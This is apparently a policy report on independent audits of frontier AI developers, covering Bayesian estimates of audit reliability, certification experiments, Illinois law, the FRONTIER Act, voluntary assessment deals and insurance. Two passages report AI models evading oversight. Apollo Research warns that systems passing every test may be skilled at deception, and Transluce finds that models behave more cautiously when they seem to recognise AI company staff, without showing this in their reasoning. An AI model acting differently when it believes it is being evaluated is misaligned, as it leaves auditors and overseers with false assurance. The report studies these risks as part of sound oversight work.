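Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much reassurance a pass deserves. The chance that a passed system has a serious flaw is the share of all systems that are flawed and pass, divided by the share of all systems that pass. Let f be the share of systems with a serious flaw, d the share of flawed systems that the audit catches, and s the share of sound systems that pass. Then:

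P(flaw | pass) = f(1 − d) ÷ [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)s]

Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that 100 out of 1,000 AI systems have a serious flaw and that 95% of the 900 sound systems pass an audit.

| Share of flawed systems the audit catches | Flawed systems that pass | Sound systems that pass | Chance that a passed system is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 30% | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
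| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10.0% |

Before the audit, each system had a 10% chance of a serious flaw. A pass lowers that to 2.3% if the audit catches 80% of flaws and to 7.6% if it catches 30%, so either pass is some evidence of safety. Someone who mistakes the weaker audit for the stronger one will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three. An audit that caught only 5% of flaws would provide no evidence of safety, because flawed systems would pass it 95% of the time, as often as sound ones.

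Most people can't tell whether a developer has passed a thorough audit or a superficial one. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard defines a rigorous audit, so thorough and superficial auditors could issue identical certificates. If half of all audits caught 80% of flaws and half caught 30%, someone who knew this but couldn't tell the two kinds apart should assume a 5% chance of a flaw.

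That figure is too low if developers seek out lenient auditors. Suppose every developer with a flawed system suspects the problem and chooses a lenient auditor, while the other developers split evenly between lenient and strict auditors. The lenient auditors would pass 70 flawed systems and about 428 sound ones. About 14% of the systems they passed would be flawed, compared with 10% of all systems before any audit. Choosing a lenient auditor would be a warning sign, but only to people who knew the auditor's reputation.

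A second certificate may also add less assurance than it seems to. If another auditor used different methods and caught 30% of the remaining flaws, the chance of a flaw would fall from 7.6% to 5.7%. If it repeated the same tests and got the same results, the chance would stay at 7.6%. Apollo Research therefore favors several independent audits with methods that are unlikely to fail together. It also warns that flawed systems that pass every test may be especially good at deception, so they could be more dangerous than the ones auditors catch.

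### When people misread the scope

The share of flaws an audit catches depends on its scope as well as the auditor's care, so a careful auditor with a narrow contract can miss more flaws than a careless one with a broad contract. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of the flaws within its scope, but the scope covers only a quarter of all flaws, perhaps those related to cyberattacks. The audit will catch 20% of flaws overall, and a system that passes will have an 8.6% chance of a flaw. That is higher than the 7.6% chance after an audit that covers everything but catches just 30% of flaws.

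Compliance audits, which Illinois will require, are also narrow, so anyone who treats a pass as a judgment on safety expects too much of it. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes research on a similar mistake in the early years of online shopping. WebTrust, a seal for websites with sound business and security practices, also raised shoppers' expectations of the products, although it was not meant to cover them. The original researchers called this an "expectation gap". A certificate for an AI company's risk management could easily raise people's opinions of its models in the same way.

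*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

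Adequacy audits come closer to what the public wants to know, but passing one also implies much more. Freedman and Hadfield wrote in Fortune that IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks "actually keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds". If the available tests cannot establish that, a stronger certificate could increase false confidence.

Publishing an audit's scope would help. NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, said that disclosing an audit's scope and methods is critical for understanding and comparing results. It also reported one commenter's view that audits should be as close as possible to a yes-or-no question if auditors can be liable for false assurance. A yes-or-no format might protect auditors, but a yes without further detail is the easiest result to misread.

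Companies may also want to withhold parts of the findings. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting outside evaluators work inside the company and publish what they found. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

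### When a pass goes out of date

After an audit, a developer might retrain the model, connect it to new tools, or sell it for a different use. A model that can only write text may know a lot about hacking without being able to do much damage, but it could be far more dangerous once it can run programs and browse the internet. A chatbot that passed when its users were office workers might be unsafe for teenagers, even if the developer had not changed it.

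Small updates can quickly raise the risk of a system that has passed a good audit. Suppose each update has an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw. A system that has passed the audit that catches 80% of flaws starts with a 2.3% chance of having one. After eight updates, or about two months at the almost weekly pace Ball described, the chance is 9.8%, nearly what it was before the audit. The audit still helps, since an unaudited system with the same updates would have a 17% chance. But anyone still relying on the original 2.3% figure would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than four.

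Apollo Research thought auditors might need to check systems regularly after release, particularly if future systems kept learning while in use. It conceded that auditing would not be practical if a system's abilities changed too drastically and quickly between checks. A certificate could at least have an expiry date and list the changes that would require a new audit.

A model may behave differently after an audit even if nobody has changed it. In August 2026, Transluce reported an experiment in which it gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but that newer models no longer show this. If a model took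 an auditor for an AI company employee, the auditor might therefore see unusually careful behavior with no sign that it was unusual.

### When a pass encourages people to take more risk

A developer with a certificate may spend less on its own checks or launch a product it would otherwise have held back. Apollo Research worried that companies would neglect their own safety work because they expected auditors to catch problems, and would use auditors as legal shields after an accident. Legal protection for certified companies, as in Fathom's design, increases the temptation because the company pays for less of the damage. The effect depends on how much protection the law gives. Connecticut's new pilot program, according to AI Frontiers, would help certified companies in court but not entirely shield them from liability.

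If developers became less careful, they could cancel out the benefit of the audit that catches 30% of flaws. Without an audit, all 100 flawed systems reach users. With one, 70 do, provided that systems that fail stay off the market. But if developers relaxed so much that 150 of the 1,000 systems had serious flaws, 105 would pass and reach users, which is more than the 100 that would have reached them without an audit.

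Users can have the same effect. If they used systems that passed 43% more than they would have used unaudited ones, and harm rose in proportion, the 70 flawed systems would do as much damage as the original 100. After an audit that catches 80% of flaws, use would have to rise fivefold to cause that much harm. People also benefit from using sound systems more, so extra use is a mistake only when they would have held back had they known how little the auditor checked. Investors probably made this mistake with highly rated mortgage securities before 2008.

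### What experiments on AI certificates have found

No study seems to have examined whether frontier developers take more risks after passing an audit. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how people respond to AI products with and without a certificate, and the results conflict.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on certification labels for AI systems. A simple label increased people's trust in the systems and their intention to use them, and labels that listed principles of trustworthy AI had a stronger effect. Seeing a labeled system also made people trust unlabeled ones less, so labels might harm a careful developer that had not sought certification. But the experiments measured stated intentions, not behavior, and the first had only 128 participants.

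*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted seals showing that a system had been formally verified, though they understood these seals least.

Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it to let a financial adviser invest. People assigned an AI adviser with no certificate invested €51,673 on average, compared with €54,454 for an AI adviser certified by TÜV (a German testing organization known for car inspections) and €56,020 for one with a mathematical proof that it followed clients' preferences. These differences could easily be due to chance, and trust did not rise either. People with the mathematically verified adviser did feel they understood it better than people whose adviser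 had no certificate. However, the researchers had told participants that the TÜV certificate did not ensure the adviser worked correctly, and a company advertising its own certificate would probably be less frank.

*Certified But Imperfect* (2026) comes closer to real behavior, because its 644 participants used an AI system to help them identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people with a certified system trusted it about 11% more than people with an uncertified one and were about 5% less vigilant. As people used the system, these differences faded and its reliability became much more important. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, but certification also helped them follow its correct advice more often.

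Participants in that study lost much of their initial overconfidence because experience showed them how well the system worked. Nobody gets that kind of feedback about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so false confidence about such risks could last for years. None of these experiments studied executives deciding whether to launch a model or legislators deciding whether an audit law was enough, though overconfidence in these groups could do the most damage.

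### When a weak audit is better than none

Supporters of auditing can accept most of this and still prefer a weak audit to none. Apollo Research argues that audits are worthwhile even if they don't find every flaw, because finding some lowers the risk. In the example, an audit that missed 70% of flaws still stopped 30 of the 100 flawed systems. Developers might also be more careful if they expected an outside check. If that reduced the number of flawed systems from 100 to 80, 56 would reach users, compared with 100 without an audit.

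Audits can also create useful records. A developer that expects an auditor to ask for test logs and incident reports has a reason to keep them, and investigators or courts may need them after an accident. Outsiders with limited access can also learn what else to ask for. METR's investigation at OpenAI had a narrow scope and relied on AI analysts that made mistakes, but *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) calls METR's public report "remarkably thorough". During the investigation, METR repeatedly asked OpenAI for more capacity to run those analysts, and OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

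These benefits depend on what happens after the audit. In 2023 Apollo Research pointed out that auditors could only make recommendations, which AI companies were free to ignore. If developers release systems that fail the audit, all 100 flawed systems still reach users, and 70 of them now have a certificate. Records help only if they are accurate, and in Gujarat the old audits gave the regulator much false information. Legal protection can also make a weak audit worse than none, because injured users lose some of their ability to sue in exchange for a check that misses most flaws.

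It may also be better to compare a weak audit with the stronger one legislators might otherwise have required than with no audit. If they would have required an audit that caught 80% of flaws, settling for one that catches 30% lets through 50 more flawed systems out of 1,000. It is hard to know in advance what they would have done. A weak law might give auditors the experience they need to do better later, or legislators might conclude that they had already dealt with the problem.

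## What current laws, bills and voluntary deals require of auditors

Illinois has enacted an audit requirement for frontier developers, and Congress is considering a stricter one. In autumn 2026, several developers also accepted outside assessments that no law required. How much pressure an auditor feels to be quick, cheap or lenient depends on details such as who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor, what standard applies, how much access and time the auditor gets, and what the public sees.

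### Illinois

The Illinois law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Capitol News Illinois reported that legislators delayed the audits from 2027 in late amendments, which also clarified who may serve as an auditor and what an audit should include. The amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others, so at least one company that may face an audit influenced the rules for auditors.

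Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay for the work, but can't make payment depend on the results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a more agreeable auditor the next year. The act doesn't define "financial interest." The term clearly covers shares, but an auditor might argue that it doesn't cover a consulting contract worth more than the audit, like the one Andersen had with Enron.

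The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on safety frameworks, which cover slightly more than the company's own promises. The imaginary developer from the start of this report would have to publish a framework covering ten subjects, follow it, and report its risk assessments with each new model. But it could still set the score at which it would hold a model back as high as it liked.

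Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI has no such standards of the kind accountants have. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the act describes a profession that does not exist. Until it exists, an auditor who does very little can claim to follow normal practice.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not mention staff interviews or direct access to models, and it sets no minimum length for an audit. Even the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues proposed includes access to the models, so an auditor who only read documents would not reach it.

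The act does help careful auditors in one way, because developers don't have to wait for an audit before they release a model. In the earlier example, nearly all the extra cost of a thorough audit came from delay. Without the delay, a thorough audit costs only $2 million more. It then makes commercial sense if the developer expects to pay for at least 1% of the damage from an accident, whereas with the delay that share would have to be almost a quarter. Illinois auditors should therefore compete much less on speed than Scholl expects, although they may still compete on price and leniency. But people could use a dangerous model for months before an auditor looks at it.

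The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must name the people who did the audit, explain their methods, describe the information they reviewed and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Readers could therefore often tell a quick review of paperwork from a serious investigation. But the developer redacts the report, and the act entitles even state officials to only a redacted copy.

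No public body licenses the auditors, repeats their work or punishes them for carelessness. The penalties apply only to developers, who can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that skipped its audit might therefore pay no more for a first violation than an AAL-2 audit would have cost, though the bad publicity could hurt it more.

The fines also give developers a reason to want a lenient auditor. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, and an honest audit report, which would go to the attorney general, would describe each material deviation. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 to find and fix problems. A developer could also use trial audits to find the most lenient auditor, since the act does not require it to publish the results. Promising less in its framework would also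 reduce a developer's risk of a fine.

Illinois will therefore create a market much like the one Scholl criticized, without the licensing that Freedman relies on to keep auditors strict. But developers cannot opt out, and they get no legal protection for passing, so a clean report is worth less to them than it would be under Fathom's voluntary design. The act also protects safety employees who report violations to the authorities, and these employees might know if the auditor never saw the worst test results.

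### Steps toward supervision in other states

Other states have begun work on the supervision that Illinois left out. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The original version of California's SB 813 never became law, but the coalition lists a later version among the measures enacted in 2026. The later version asks a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for IVOs. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from selling AI audits, though being listed does not show that an auditor is competent.

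The AI section of Massachusetts' Mass Wins Act pairs annual compliance audits with risk evaluations about every four months. In the earlier example of a model with weekly updates, if nobody found any flaws after the first audit, the chance of a serious one would rise from 2.3% to about 18% after four months, 25% after six months and 42% after a year. More frequent checks could therefore do more for safety than a somewhat more thorough annual audit, if each check is a real test.

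### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, went much further than Illinois. It would have made every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire an IVO licensed by the director of CAISI. The IVO would have checked both compliance and adequacy twice a year. But these rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. That would have discouraged investors from funding new IVOs and weakened the threat of losing a license, because a license is worth less if the market for it may soon disappear.

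The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which followed in July, has no expiry date. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years, would need a yearly compliance audit on terms much like those in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need an IVO to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, would license the IVOs. The Under Secretary could raise the size and computing thresholds but not lower them, so a company that learned to build dangerous models with less computing power might escape the rules.

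The federal compliance audit would improve on the Illinois version by giving auditors a right to see systems and talk to staff. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which would make it harder for developers to pass by promising very little. But compliance auditors would not need a license, so this part of the bill would leave them as unsupervised as auditors in Illinois.

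The bill would create the market that Scholl criticized, and its supporters see this as a strength. Fathom praises it for licensing "competing verification organizations" that can improve their methods over time. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the bill stays flexible by not writing detailed technical standards into law.

Very large developers would choose their own IVOs. The bill requires them to "retain" one, which implies they would also pay for it. Regulations would have to cover conflicts of interest and make IVOs disclose their funding sources. But the bill itself does not limit how long an IVO can work for the same developer or how much of its income can come from one client. It also applies the IVO requirement to fewer companies than the June draft did, so losing one client would hurt an IVO more.

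#### The standard and the assessments

IVOs would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits, and a disaster involving it would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that thinks the chance of disaster is 1% would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and pass the developer, while one that thinks the chance is 6% would calculate a loss of $60 billion and fail it. No existing test can reliably distinguish these risks, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts, and the developer would prefer to hire the more optimistic one. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for assessments, which could reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

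IVOs would have a right to see unredacted records, access systems and interview staff, and their reports would have to describe any significant limits on their access. A developer that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day, or $7 million a week, which is more than the $5 million a week that delay cost the developer in the earlier example. Assessments would also cover models that developers use only internally, including research models like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face.

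As in Illinois, developers would not have to wait for an assessment before releasing a model, which should reduce the pressure to finish it quickly. Each IVO would decide how often to report, but at least every six months. This would give IVOs another way to compete, because a developer might prefer one that promised to report only that often.

The law would add some time pressure by giving a developer 14 days to describe its response to an IVO's recommended changes, and the IVO another seven days to decide whether that response is adequate. This may be enough time for a simple software fix, but probably not for a new way to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

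The IVO would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer would have less opportunity to soften the findings before the government saw them. The IVO and the developer could still discuss a draft beforehand. The developer would also have to publish a redacted version within 30 days, which the June draft did not require. Federal or participating state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review any redaction they thought was too broad.

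#### What happens after a bad assessment

Transformer reported in June that the draft did not appear to force companies to follow an IVO's recommendations. An aide to Trahan said the introduced bill would require them to do exactly what the IVO considered necessary. The FRONTIER Act would instead require developers to say what they will do about each recommendation, and the IVO to say whether this is enough. Later regulations would set when changes are compulsory.

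The government would have much stronger powers in an emergency. If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. A developer that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. These powers would make strict assessments more useful to the public, but they would also give developers more reason to want a lenient IVO, so supervising IVOs well would become more important.

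#### Who would supervise the IVOs

To get a license, an IVO would have to submit its methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with new technology, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, much as engineering colleges repeated auditors' measurements in Gujarat. This could do a great deal to keep IVOs honest, but the bill does not require random checks, so a dishonest IVO's chance of getting caught would depend on how often the Under Secretary used this power.

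The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Under the June draft, an IVO could have lost its license even if it had warned the developer and the developer had ignored the warning. The FRONTIER Act protects an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution, if the safeguards were inadequate because the developer failed to act. This is an important improvement because it gives IVOs a reason to report problems in writing. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

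All this supervision would need money and staff. According to Transformer, the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. The FRONTIER Act sets no budget for the Under Secretary's work on IVOs, but it requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, and what threatens their independence. Congress could learn from these reports if the market started to behave as Scholl predicts, though the reports would not stop a lax IVO.

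Lawsuits would put very little pressure on IVOs. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless a victim can prove that the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some immunity may be necessary to attract firms to the market, but with this much, a careless IVO would risk little except its license and reputation. Fathom's voluntary design rewards developers that pass by making them harder to sue, but the bill gives developers no similar protection.

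#### The bill's prospects

In September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it passes, it will generally prevent states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk audit requirements on developers, so the Illinois audits might never happen. Illinois had instead planned to let developers comply with its law by meeting equivalent or stricter federal requirements.

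In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the bill for restricting state laws and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft would have protected whistleblowers from retaliation. Leaving out that protection weakens the supervision of both IVOs and developers, because employees may be the first to know that an assessment missed something.

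### The voluntary deals of autumn 2026

On September 29 the White House released an accord with some of the world's largest AI companies. It calls on them to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings and the company's response. The American rules for financial audits give a board committee more control, because it also chooses the auditor.

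Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do these assessments, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm to assess controls that the firm had helped design, or agree to a scope that left out major risks. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai is right about this gap, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules.

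The accord comes closest to the market that Scholl fears. It creates demand for assessments without setting a minimum standard for them, and no licensing body can remove a firm that does poor work. A careful auditor would have to persuade clients to pay more for thoroughness that the accord does not require. Some companies may still pay for it, for example if their customers or insurers ask for it.

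Competition also shows signs of producing better services. Desai describes a new service from AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, the specialist insurer that has donated to AVERI. It combines a SOC 2 examination, a common check on how companies protect data, with technical tests of AI agents. The tests run every quarter, more often than Illinois or the FRONTIER Act would require. But tests of business agents may reveal little about whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon.

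In November, OpenAI engaged Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors, according to *OpenAI holt vier unabhängige Prüfer ins eigene Haus* (Dobler, 2026). Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. Using several evaluators with different skills follows a recommendation in the September open letter. It also makes overlooking a problem riskier for each evaluator, because the others might report it.

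This arrangement is less like the market Scholl described. The evaluators are not selling a certificate that gives OpenAI legal protection, so OpenAI has less to gain from choosing lenient ones. Few other organizations have comparable experience, and people would notice if OpenAI replaced METR with an unknown firm after a critical report. Evaluators who work inside a company can also follow up on strange results without waiting for another invitation. METR had to wait for one after the attack on Hugging Face.

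But OpenAI still chose all four evaluators, and no law requires it to keep them. Concern about future access had already affected how METR wrote its earlier report on OpenAI. Private agreements determine who gets paid, how long the evaluators stay and what they can publish. A developer could offer better terms than any current law requires, then decline to renew them if the findings embarrassed it. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, similarly questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

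### The arrangements compared

The federal bill's licensed assessments would offer the strongest protection against lenient auditors, but the bill is not yet law. Illinois has already enacted an audit requirement, with much weaker supervision.

| | Illinois SB 315 | June draft | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | Voluntary deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer |
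| Who pays | Developer; fee cannot depend on results | Developer, by implication | Developer; fee cannot depend on results | Developer, by implication | Depends on private terms |
| Standard | The act's rules and the developer's own framework | Compliance and adequacy | The developer's own framework, subject to federal minimums | Adequacy: expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Under the accord, whether internal controls work |
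| Access | Necessary materials | Records, staff and systems | Records, staff and systems | Records, staff and systems | Depends on private terms |
| Timing | Yearly; no minimum length | Every six months | Yearly; no minimum length | At least every six months; seven days to judge fixes | Depends on private terms |
| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | No audit report required | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Depends on private terms |
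| Who supervises the auditor | Nobody | CAISI | Nobody | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | No licensing body |
| Does it create the market Scholl criticized? | Yes, without licensing | Yes, with licensing | Yes, without licensing | Yes, with licensing and possible repeat assessments | The accord does; OpenAI's deals do so only partly |

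## Ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit

A developer has power over its auditor because it chooses and pays the auditor, sets the schedule and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Some proposed remedies would take away one of these powers but keep a market of private auditors. Others would bring in an insurer with its own money at risk, or move the testing to a government agency or a single body funded by the industry.

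### Changes within the audit market

In the earlier examples, a quick audit saved the developer $47 million compared with a thorough one. An auditor that could keep a $10 million client by being lenient, but could lose a license worth $40 million, would be strict only if its chance of getting caught was above 25%. The table uses these examples to give a rough estimate of what each rule change could do on its own, assuming that rotation halves the business a lenient auditor can hope to keep and that liability adds $60 million in damages to the loss of a license.

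| Rule | What the developer saves by choosing the quick audit | Chance of getting caught needed to keep the auditor strict |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $47 million | Above 25% |
| A public body assigns the auditor | Nothing, because it cannot choose | Close to zero |
| A pooled levy pays, but the developer still chooses | $45 million | Above 25% |
| Every audit lasts at least 12 weeks | $2 million | Above 25% |
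| Developers must change auditors regularly | $47 million | Above 12.5% |
| Auditors must pay for damage caused by careless work | $47 million | Above 10% |

Assigning auditors to companies would reduce auditors' dependence the most, because a lenient auditor could no longer expect more work from the client in return. The client could still offer a secret payment or a job. Assignment also requires a reasonable number of qualified auditors. For a specialized danger such as biological weapons, there might be only two or three, and officials would have to know which of them were competent. Developers also could not reward an auditor for finding a faster way to test thoroughly, which is one of the benefits Hadfield and Clark expect from a market.

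A pooled levy achieves little if developers still choose their auditors, because delay costs them far more than the fee. The plan in Tech Policy Press therefore combines pooled payment with assignment. Each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. A company that spent $19 billion would owe about $10 million, and one that spent $100 billion would owe $50 million. Either sum would pay for several audits at the second of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues describe. Assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel.

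The plan relies on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to bring the companies together and provide the initial funding. Unless a law made the levy compulsory, a company that disliked its assessment could stop contributing. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) recommends agreements that commit companies to several years of funding and model access, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either.

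Minimum audit times would remove most of the incentive to rush. At present, developers largely control the schedule. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes an approach in which developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. A developer may know best when a model is ready for testing, but it also has a launch date to meet. But an auditor could meet a minimum time by working for three weeks and waiting for nine. A minimum number of tests or staff hours would be harder to evade, though it could still waste money on low-risk models.

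Rotating auditors makes each client less valuable to them, and the next auditor might expose what the last one missed. The Tech Policy Press plan would require rotation after a set period, as Britain does for the auditors of listed companies. But Gujarat already limited auditors to three consecutive years at a factory, and their reports were still unreliable. Rotation also loses what an auditor has learned about a company. METR substantially revised its report on OpenAI after each return visit, and a new auditor would have had to start again.

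Repeat checks make a lenient auditor more likely to get caught. If a public body re-examined half of all audits and recognized a poor one 60% of the time, a poor audit would have a 30% chance of being caught, which would be enough on its own to keep the auditor in the table strict. This would be affordable because there are so few frontier developers. If ten developers had two audits each a year and a repeat cost $3 million, as much as a thorough audit, repeating half of them would cost $30 million a year. Finding the staff would be harder than finding the money, because they would need the same scarce skills as the original auditors.

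If auditors were liable for damages, they would have more to lose by being careless. But a small auditor could not pay $60 million, so liability would do little to deter it unless it also had to carry insurance. Open-ended liability could also drive careful firms away. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, protects licensed IVOs from nearly all liability claims. One compromise would be to hold auditors liable for skipping required work but not for honestly missing something.

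All of this would be easier if auditors had standards to follow. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues for a permanent board that would keep updating audit methods as AI changes. In Europe, the technology policy think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office to accredit and oversee evaluators, and wants public grants and competitions to help build the field. Desai would have assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they start and undergo independent quality reviews. She warns that standards must also be practical for smaller developers, who might not be able to afford an expensive process.

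A standards board could itself become dependent on the industry, which has most of the money and expertise. Nguyen and colleagues would have AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but not for the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Organizations with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations. That division is sensible, but someone else must then pay for the standards. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for assessors unpredictable and insufficient, so taxpayers would probably have to fund the standards.

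### Required liability insurance

An essay in AI Frontiers, also published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead of letting them hire their own certifiers. With its own money at stake, an insurer could charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. If the insurer hired a private auditor, the auditor would work for a company that loses money when the auditor misses something.

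In the earlier example, a thorough audit was two percentage points more likely to prevent a $10 billion accident. An insurer that covered $1 billion of the damage would expect the thorough audit to save it $20 million, and could cut the developer's premium by up to that much. That discount would not persuade a developer that saves $47 million by choosing the quick audit. For the discount alone to be enough, the policy would have to cover at least $2.35 billion. An insurer could also refuse to sell any policy without a thorough audit, and a developer that needed insurance to operate would then have to get one.

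A rival insurer might drop that condition to win the business. Unlike a lenient IVO, it would be risking its own capital, but it might collect premiums against a rare disaster for decades before it had to pay a claim. Insurance regulators would need to make sure it kept enough money in reserve. Insurance can also make the insured company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its mistakes.

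Researchers disagree about whether insurers would make AI safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will set prices that encourage developers to reduce their risks. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful. Trout now works for the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, but did the research before joining.

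Trout's best evidence that insurers can price rare disasters comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s, with very little data, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 years of a reactor's operation. That proved roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated once every 20,000 years. Testers can also attack a live AI system quite cheaply to find its weaknesses, which nobody could do with a nuclear plant.

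The comparison is also weaker because AI changes much faster than reactors do. Trout accepts that this is a difficulty and points to cyberattack insurers, who used to rely on long annual questionnaires but now scan their clients' systems continuously. If AI insurers could not tell careful developers from careless ones, they could still base premiums on each developer's size and activity. That would discourage the whole industry from expanding recklessly, though it would not reward any one company for taking more care.

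Insurers can sometimes save money without making anyone safer. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings could have become evidence of negligence. An AI insurer might likewise prefer an auditor who wrote little down. Trout recommends disclosure rules and a law that makes developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent. Under that law, hiding evidence of negligence would no longer reduce what the insurer pays for those catastrophes.

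The largest disasters could also cost more than any insurer can pay. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough coverage for lawsuits over much smaller harms. After the September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, insurers limited or dropped terrorism coverage, and the government had to step in. Developers might be unable to buy full coverage for an AI catastrophe even if a law required it. If the law required less, insurers would have no financial interest in preventing damage above the limit.

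There are several ways to stretch the available money:

- **A mutual.** Trout favors a nonprofit insurer that AI companies would own together. Each company would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would want the others to be careful, and none would control the board alone. Trout warns against letting a company insure itself through its own subsidiary, which would not be independent enough to check it.
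- **A government insurer.** Trout (2024) proposed that the government cover AI disasters and charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on risk and computing power. Officials would then have to price the risk and resist pressure to keep the fee low.
- **Catastrophe bonds.** AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising money from investors, who would receive regular payments from the developer but lose their investment if a defined disaster occurred. Regulators could make a minimum amount compulsory. The contract would have to define the disaster clearly enough to prevent years of argument over whether it had happened.
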